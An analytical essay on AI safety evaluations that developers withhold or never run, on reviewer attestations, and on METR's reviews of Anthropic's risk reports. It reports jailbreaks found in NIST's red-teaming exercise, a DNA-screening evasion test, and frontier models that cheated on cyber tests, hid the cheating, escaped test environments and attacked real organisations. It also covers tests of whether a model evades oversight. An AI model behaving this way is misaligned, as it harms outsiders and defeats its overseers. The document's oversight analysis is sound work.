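A model trained on a test's questions can score well from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 had trained on public puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, so the scores in Anthropic's system card come from a semi-private set. The risk of memorization justifies withholding only the questions, and only while developers still use the test.

Retiring a test can remove one reason for withholding its questions, but another may still apply. Anthropic plans to drop a test called "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" from future system cards. In it, a model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and tries to get them past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Once the test is retired, nobody needs to keep its questions out of training data, but good answers to them would be just as dangerous.

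The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the details of an unpatched vulnerability private until the developer fixes it, or for a preset time such as 12 months. In the meantime, members of the trusted network may learn that a model is exploitable without learning which model or how. The preset time matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and some will never receive the fix. Without a time limit, a finding about such a model could stay private indefinitely.

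### The red-teaming exercise of October 2024

In autumn 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an online contest to break the safeguards of three language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes the contest from the organisers' side. The organisers enrolled 457 participants and chose from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person in late October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Four owners of AI products had applied to have their products attacked. The red teamers were also to judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's catalogue of the risks of generative AI, was a useful guide.

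The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, reports that around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to bypass the products' safeguards. For example, prompts in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati got Meta's Llama model to share information about joining terrorist groups. Other products disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. The researchers reportedly also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to be useful in practice.

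The participants wrote a report that was never published. One of them confirmed this in a September 2025 blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hinted at the cause by writing "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions". Donald Trump returned to office that month. Several people familiar with the matter had told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. Another participant suspected hostility to topics related to diversity and inclusion. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

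These are second-hand accounts from mostly unnamed people, and they differ. The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for this kind of red teaming, so general opposition to such testing is an unlikely motive. The plan also directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its framework, which suggests that fear of the subject matter is a more likely one. If officials were trying to avoid a conflict with people not yet in office, nobody had to order them to suppress anything.

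Security could have been a more defensible reason for withholding part of the report. Some of the 139 attacks may have worked for months afterwards, and publishing the prompts would have helped people use them. But company representatives attended the exercise and could start repairs at once, and the 12-month delay the Frontier Model Forum suggests would have ended in October 2025. Security does not justify withholding the number of attacks or the finding that a public NIST document was too vague.

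In their October 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues called the results "scientifically significant" but did not include them. They attributed the exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thanked their colleagues at NIST at the end. The participant's earlier post, *Red Teaming*, had named the agency's programme while the online round was still under way. The name the paper withheld was therefore already public, and none of the reasons in the table can justify withholding it.

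### Hard cases

Sometimes a score itself seems dangerous because it indicates that a model could help build a weapon. Anthropic has published such scores. In September 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. It concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Those scores might encourage an attacker to try Claude, but they contain no instructions, and the generally released version has safeguards that Anthropic built for this situation. The danger would be greater if a strong model were freely available without safeguards.

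The Frontier Model Forum allows for more secrecy in such cases. It marks eight of its 18 kinds of information as dependent on the result, and when a model has crossed a danger threshold, it accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want extra openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details should be fairly harmless. Each idea is sensible on its own, but together they make the amount of detail a signal. If a developer publishes 20 pages on each weak model and one paragraph on a strong one, readers can infer the result from the length alone. This does no harm if the developer states the risk level anyway, but a developer that wants to hide the level has to fix the amount of detail before it sees the result.

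A developer may also report only that a model is "below threshold", which hides how close the model came. On the DNA screening test, Anthropic's lower level of concern begins when a model meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens using at least one method. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one pathogen, but a model that succeeded with nine would also have been below the threshold. Similarly, "above threshold" can hide how far a model exceeded the threshold. On a test of virology questions with images, Anthropic's threshold was the average score of human experts, 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times as high. If a precise score is too sensitive to publish, the developer can still give a range and state the threshold.

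Delaying a result is a form of withholding, and the harm it does depends on how long people use the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July. If it had held back a result on Opus 4.6 for 12 months, the result would have appeared in February 2027, too late for most of the customers who had to choose a model in the spring of 2026. A late report can still show whether the release was a mistake, but the developer needs to commit to a publication date so that readers can hold it to that date. Google gave no date when it called its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "forthcoming".

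Refusing to confirm that a test exists is even harder to do well. Suppose a government institute tests four out of ten models and wants to keep secret which four. If it answers "no comment" about all ten, a reader can give each model only a 40% chance of having been tested. If it denies testing the other six, readers can infer that it tested the four it won't comment on. The institute can therefore keep the secret only by also refusing to comment on models it didn't test, which withholds a good deal of harmless information from readers.

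The best argument for hiding a test's existence is that naming its subject would reveal a threat that few people have thought of. Even then, the developer can disclose that the test exists without revealing the threat, for example by writing "We also ran biological tests that we do not describe here."

### Caution and overuse

A developer can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one, so when experts are unsure whether a laboratory detail is dangerous, they are right to leave it out. This argument for secrecy is much weaker for scores and conclusions, which seldom help anyone do harm, and it hardly applies to the fact that a test exists.

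People who redact documents have reasons to remove more than the dangerous material. An employee may be blamed for letting a dangerous sentence through but will probably never hear about cutting a harmless one. The developer also benefits when a cut removes something embarrassing, and outsiders can rarely test the claim that a cut was made for security. Unnecessary cuts instead harm researchers, who cannot repeat the study or notice a flaw in its grading, and customers, who have to take the conclusion on trust.

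A reviewer who has read the full text can catch some of this. The research group METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version. For the August report, Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal documents, code and chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by noting the model's conflict of interest. Such a check is quick and may catch careless cuts, but Anthropic trained the model and decided what it could see, so outsiders have little reason to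 treat the review as independent.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was pleasantly surprised by how many unflattering facts Anthropic had disclosed in August. He called the company's report a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

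## Unperformed evaluations and the reasons for not running them

A developer that did not run a test can report only its reason, and reasons differ widely in what they imply about the model. The main question is whether the decision depended on the score the developer expected. Skipping a test made of photographs because the model cannot read images is harmless. But if the developer's last model came close to the danger threshold on a test and the developer skips that test for its new model, readers have cause to worry that the new model would have crossed the threshold.

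| Reason for not testing | Evidence that would support it | What to conclude about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The test does not apply | A named feature that the model lacks, such as image input | This route to harm is closed for as long as the feature is missing |
| An easier test settled the question | The easier test's score, and an argument that nobody could pass the harder test without passing it | Low, if the model clearly failed the easier test |
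| A similar model has results | Those results, and a few tests run on both models | About the same as for the other model |
| The test is saturated or invalid | The old scores, or a description of the fault | Unknown, and for a dangerous ability probably higher than before |
| The test is unsafe to run | An incident or near miss, and the conditions for starting again | Higher than average |
| Time or money ran out | The cost, and a date by which the test will take place | Average at best, since the developer chose the release date |
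| The evaluator had no access | Statements from the evaluator and from whoever refused | Depends on who refused, and on what they knew |
| Nobody considered it | A dated list of the risks that the developer did consider | About what one would expect of other models of similar ability |

A developer with several reasons for not running an evaluation tends to give the one that sounds best, so the evidence in the middle column matters more than the stated reason.

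### When the developer thinks it knows the answer

"Does not apply" is the easiest reason to check, but it can go out of date. A developer may add web browsing or image input months after a release, and a test that did not apply at launch then becomes relevant.

An easier test can replace a harder one if no model could pass the harder test without passing the easier one. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is very unlikely to be able to design one. Other substitutions need more justification. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats can be more severe than chemical ones, and that it uses the results as indicators for both. Severity is a sensible reason to prioritize biological tests, but it is no reason to expect their results to predict performance on chemical tests.

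The substitution did little harm here, because OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in the combined category and applied the matching safeguards. A developer can often skip a test safely if it acts as though the model had failed it. This is safe only up to the capability level the safeguards are adequate for, and OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called "Critical".

The card also contains good evidence that one model's results can substitute for another's. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.5 Instant at very high reasoning effort, although users get it at low effort, and it still did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking. If OpenAI had skipped the remaining cyber tests on Instant, readers could have used Thinking's results as a rough upper limit. Google had less evidence in May 2025, when it relied on the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for every severe risk except cyberattacks.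 The EU's code of practice also lets developers rely on similar models under certain conditions.

Even two versions of a model with the same name can perform differently. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested two *checkpoints* (copies saved at different points in training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a month apart. It used *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that the model attacks in many steps. Taking over one range, which imitates a corporate network, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

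Those figures alone are weak evidence of progress, since two equally able models would show a gap that large in the later one's favour nearly one time in five. But the later checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic gave its partners the later checkpoint, so if the institute had tested only the earlier one, it would have described a weaker model than the partners were using. A disclosure should therefore name the checkpoint tested, and if nobody repeated the test on the released version, the evaluation is unperformed for that version.

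### Retired and broken tests

A test is *saturated* when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, so the scores no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI said it introduced a new set of content tests, the "Production Benchmarks", because its "Standard" evaluations had become relatively saturated. The new tests use conversations representative of difficult real ones and focus on cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. A score is the share of responses that follow OpenAI's policy.

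On the new tests, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.703 for gore and 0.806 for sexual content, compared with 0.867 and 0.857 for GPT-5.3 Instant. Both declines were statistically significant. The image tests in the same card seem close to saturation, because none of the four models compared scored below 0.969 in any category. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in all four categories, and OpenAI judged the two to be on par. That may be right, but a small decline is hard to tell from noise when every score is so close to the maximum.

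OpenAI handled the change of tests fairly well. It ran the new benchmarks on three older models, so readers can follow the trend on them. It also explained that it had merged its "harassment" category into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". Without that note, someone comparing the card with an older one might have thought two evaluations were missing.

Saturation is good news in a test of conduct, where a near-perfect score shows that the model at least handles the easy cases. But a model that saturates a test of a dangerous ability can do nearly everything in it, so the developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is not dangerous. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saturated the AI Security Institute's suite of cyber tasks in the spring. When an evaluator retires such a test, readers should treat the last score as a minimum and assume that later models are at least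 as capable.

A replacement evaluation may take months to build and then be useful only briefly. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure a harder range called "Zero Energy". The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

Other tests give invalid results because the model cheats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A score gained by cheating does not measure the intended skill, so an evaluator may have to discard it, but should still report the cheating as a finding about the model's conduct.

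### Tests that are unsafe to run

Cyber evaluations can harm outsiders if the model escapes the test environment. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic also admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached other organisations.

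Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models in July 2026 and later resumed them. It described the halt on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Stopping was defensible, since another breach would have harmed people who had never agreed to take part. But when a test is not run because it is dangerous, readers should count that danger as evidence of the ability under test, since a weak model is unlikely to break out of a test and into a stranger's computers.

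A developer could also use "unsafe" as a permanent excuse for not running an evaluation. It can guard against suspicion of this by publishing when it halted testing, when it resumed and what it fixed in between. The dates also show which releases the halt could have affected. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, so its customers have reason to ask which outside cyber tests were complete by then.

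### Deadlines and blind spots

A developer that says it ran out of time for an evaluation was working to a release date it set itself. The reason is sometimes fair, as when an outside evaluator needs months to build a new range and the model is ready in weeks. Even so, the developer decided that the release mattered more than the result, and it probably had some idea of what the result would be. The claim is more believable if the developer gives a date for the test and keeps to it. Cost can also be a fair reason, since a large trial with human participants may be too expensive to run for every minor update. But a developer that can afford to train a frontier model will struggle to justify skipping a set of multiple-choice questions because of cost.

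A developer cannot report that it skipped a test it never thought of. In the Zero Energy exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which the institute had not seen a model do before. A developer writing a system card a year earlier could easily have had no test for this behavior and so nothing to report as unperformed. Developers can, however, publish a dated list of the risks they considered. If a risk is missing from the list, readers can then tell that the developer overlooked it rather than decided not to test for it, and can ask about it.

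### The models that the UK institute did not get

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary and failed within three months.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK's safety testing institute, although similar American organisations had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

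The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Anthropic's own statement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" gives no reason for the restriction, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

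All the explanations reported in September came from unnamed sources. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, according to a source in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times story, but this was unconfirmed. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

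The American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says Anthropic appeared to have followed the request when it held back Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but the institute received GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in the same month. Either US agencies had finished reviewing Astra in time, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

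A named official has confirmed that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, but much less is known about the three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro understood the White House request to cover these models but added "if confirmed", and neither company answered its questions. Even if the request to wait did cover them, the institute may still have received a model or already finished its work. The pre-release tests for these three models are therefore listed as "status unknown".

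On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. He was "very confident" about the latest generation but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That period runs from the first press report of the request to the first press report of the reversal. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was 40 days.

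By 1 December the institute had published its results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and planned to try Zero Energy on other companies' models. It still has no legal power to demand a model. After Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned at the end of November that AI was nearing a "tipping point", his office was still offering companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

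If a government blocked the test as a matter of general policy, readers can infer nothing from its absence about how Mythos 5.1 would have scored. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic excluded the institute because it feared the result, but that seems unlikely, since Anthropic published some worrying virology scores for the model. Readers still lost a second opinion from a body outside the United States, and Anthropic could easily have said who made the decision.

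### Tests that stop short

An evaluation may not answer the question it was meant to answer, often because the model gets too little opportunity to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute measures part of the trend in cyber skills with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Shah (2026) points out in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this limit makes models easy to compare but understates what they can achieve. On the corporate network range, the institute allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving when the model reached the limit, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

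A success under a tight effort limit counts in full, because more effort would not take the ability away, but a failure shows only that the model could not do the task within that limit. If a developer reports that a model stayed "below threshold", readers therefore need to know the limit and whether the score was still rising when the model reached it. OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound" for this reason. The institute likewise called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". However, the simulated network had no human defenders, so the findings are a floor for the models' skill but perhaps not for their chances against a company that is watching its network.

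Some tests end before reaching the capability they are meant to measure. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office network that leads to the industrial controls. It never reached the controls, so the institute declined to conclude that it would have failed there. The attempt tested only the office network stage, leaving the test of industrial controls unperformed despite the score. An attacker who already had access to the control system would have learned little from that score.

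An evaluator may also give up early, for example by planning ten attempts but stopping after the first four fail. A model that succeeds three times in ten, as the later checkpoint did on Cooling Tower, has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of failing four times in a row but a less than 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, so stopping after four makes the evaluator much more likely to miss the ability. Stopping after an early success doesn't carry this risk, because one success shows that the model can do the task. A disclosure should give the planned number of attempts, the actual number and the reason for stopping.

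### With and without safeguards

Testing a model only with its safeguards on leaves a larger gap. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards. That capability matters if someone bypasses the refusals or steals the model. A test with the safeguards off measures the capability, but not what an ordinary user could get out of the model.

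*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, examined the disclosures for seven AI systems from six developers and found that most companies reported tests either with or without safeguards, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not define the term or give results with safeguards on. Google and Alibaba published only results with safeguards, for Gemini 1.5 and Qwen-2.5 respectively. Meta offered one vague sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

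The post appeared in July 2025, but its findings date from early that year. They describe the safety report on OpenAI's Deep Research as still to come, although OpenAI had published it in February.

To show why both tests matter, Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment on four models. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to avoid refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

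| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

In the first column alone, o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying, and in the second alone, o1 looks no different from Gemini. Only the two columns together show that GPT-4o is both knowledgeable and compliant. The danger thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, are only illustrative, so the experiment is better evidence for running both tests than for any verdict on the four models.

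Some of this has since changed. Google published scores for dangerous cyber skills with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant has one section on capabilities and another on biological and cyber safeguards. FAR.AI had also asked for government institutes to get models without safeguards, and the British institute tested both Astra models without the usual protections against helping with attacks. Most of the releases from Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis reviewed still have no safety disclosure.

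"Without safeguards" can still mean several things. OpenAI ran its content tests without "system-level safeguards", the filters around a model, but kept the refusals that it trains into the model. In one of the biological capability tests, models refused some of the questions. If a grader marks a refusal as a wrong answer, the model looks less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI also adds a filter to keep graphic sexual content from reaching users, but the content-test score of 0.806 comes from the model without that filter, so it doesn't show how much gets through.

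## What to say about reviewers and their access

Readers cannot check a result that a developer withholds, and they can seldom check a claim that nobody ran a test. A reviewer who has seen the material can check for them and publish an attestation, a statement of what the reviewer saw and concluded. How far readers should rely on the attestation depends largely on what the developer let the reviewer see.

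A reviewer could truthfully publish the sentence "We have reviewed this decision and have no objection" whether it read the withheld result in full or only the developer's summary, but its approval is much more informative in the first case. Suppose 100 developers each withhold one result, and 20 of those results are bad enough that readers ought to know. A reviewer that reads all of them in full objects to 18 of the bad ones and none of the others. Of the 82 it approves, 2 are bad, so its approval lowers the chance of a bad result from 20% to about 2%. A reviewer that sees only the developers' summaries might object to just 5 of the bad ones. Of the 95 it then approves, 15 are bad, so its approval lowers the chance only to about 16%.

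### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a rule on attestations. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of the eight work at METR and two at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Both organisations now review Anthropic's risk reports.

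The standard has 28 criteria, each a question about how a report describes an evaluation. Some concern the test itself, such as the number of questions and how graders scored the answers. Others concern the conditions, such as the exact model version, the safeguards that were on and the number of runs. The last five concern the developer's conclusions, including what would have proved them wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about their meaning. Some criteria are alternatives, so no ordinary test is subject to all 28. If people grade the test and compare the results with human performance, 23 apply. If a model grades it and there is no human comparison, 22 apply.

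Outsiders can score a report against the criteria. The score measures only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly.

Some criteria ask for details that could help someone misuse a model. A report loses no marks for leaving these details out if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria where they expect this to be necessary, but developers may also withhold details under other criteria in this way if they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest, a condition that trade secrets would not obviously meet.

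STREAM's main weakness is that it grades only the evaluations a report includes. If a developer runs six biological tests and leaves out the two with the worst results, the other four can still earn full marks. One criterion helps a little. It covers whether the report states which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, so a reader may notice that a listed result is missing. The attestation rule doesn't help, since the independent body receives the details missing from a reported test and may never hear of an unreported one. Version 1 also covers only benchmarks, with some preliminary guidance on human uplift trials.

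### The contents of an attestation

*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes that auditors publish the context of their work along with its results. It compiles recommendations from earlier research into six features. An audit card would describe the auditors' expertise and track record, what they set out to measure, and when their findings will be out of date. It would also say what access they had to the model, including whether they could see its internal workings and whether its safeguards were on, and how much computing power, time and money they had. Finally, it would explain how the auditors were chosen, who paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods.

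Staufer and colleagues do not cover how evaluators should share audit cards, or with whom. This is a serious gap for a reviewer of withheld material, because the developer may control what the reviewer can publish. The reviewer also has to judge the redactions, unlike someone who only runs a test. An attestation therefore needs most of what an audit card contains, plus a few further items.

| An attestation should state | Why readers need it |
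|---|---|
| Who the reviewer is | An expert on cyberattacks may be unable to judge a virology test |
| Who pays the reviewer, in money or in kind | A reviewer may go easy on a company it depends on |
| What the reviewer saw | Approval of a summary is worth less than approval of the full text |
| What it did not see, and whether it asked | The worst material may be in what the developer refused to show |
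| How long it had | A reviewer with two days will catch only obvious problems |
| Whether it agrees with the result | It may have checked the redactions and nothing else |
| Whether it agrees with each redaction and its stated reason | A single overall approval can cover four good cuts and one bad one |
| Any dissent among the reviewers | A narrow majority and a unanimous team can publish the same verdict |
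| Who could edit or block the attestation | If the developer can block criticism, readers may see only praise |

The reviewer should also state whether it saw a complete list of the evaluations the developer ran on the model. This would remedy STREAM's weakness. A reviewer with the list can confirm that the report mentions every test, or state how many it omits, without revealing what they measured.

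### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. For the review, it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) shows in more detail how such a review works. Anthropic's report covered the *sabotage risk* of Claude Opus 4.6, the danger that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version. It also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

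METR considered questions that readers can't answer from the redactions alone: what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR found these labels broadly appropriate, though one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth cut "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security". In METR's view, publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

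METR also learned things that were not in the report. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but reported only that the test had failed to bring out the model's full ability. When METR asked how the model had done, Anthropic replied that its performance was low. Anthropic also told METR that another test, of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR then worried slightly less about that ability, but thought Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely to have undetected faults.

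However, METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included each piece of this private information in the report. METR gave a verdict on five marked redactions, but readers have no such verdict on what Anthropic left out without marking it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found much of the reasoning weak. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also objected to how Anthropic had judged the model's abilities, which was mainly through a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, perhaps under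 pressure. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that anyone deciding whether to release the model would have lacked.

METR received the draft report on 11 February and had two weeks before sending Anthropic a draft of its review. After Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, METR updated its review within a day. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact the review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR disclosed all of these terms, but not who funded the review or whether Anthropic had refused any of its requests.

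In its May review of Anthropic's next risk report, METR agreed that the risk from automated AI research was very low. It based this conclusion on what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. If it had published only the word "agree", readers would have taken it as an endorsement of Anthropic's evidence.

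A reviewer can disclose the terms of its review briefly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so in two short paragraphs at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They explained that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with an even shorter statement that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions.

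The latest review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the August report and extensive internal data.

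METR used the same access for a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

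These cuts mattered much more than those in March, when the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have METR's answer to perhaps the most important question in the assessment, but cannot see how METR reached it.

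### What embedded evaluators may publish

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence", as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent evaluation but lacks clear instructions on how it should work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

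Two people with knowledge of the negotiations over terms told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that the account fitted all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

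On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that sort evaluators into three tiers of access. METR is in the highest tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.

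| Reviewer and date | What it could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to questions | Redactions and a general veto |
| METR, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Redactions and a general veto |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | A private version of the August report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redactions, whose existence and importance METR could disclose |
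| METR's embedded team, announced October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrowly defined redactions that METR can publicly dispute, and no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices |
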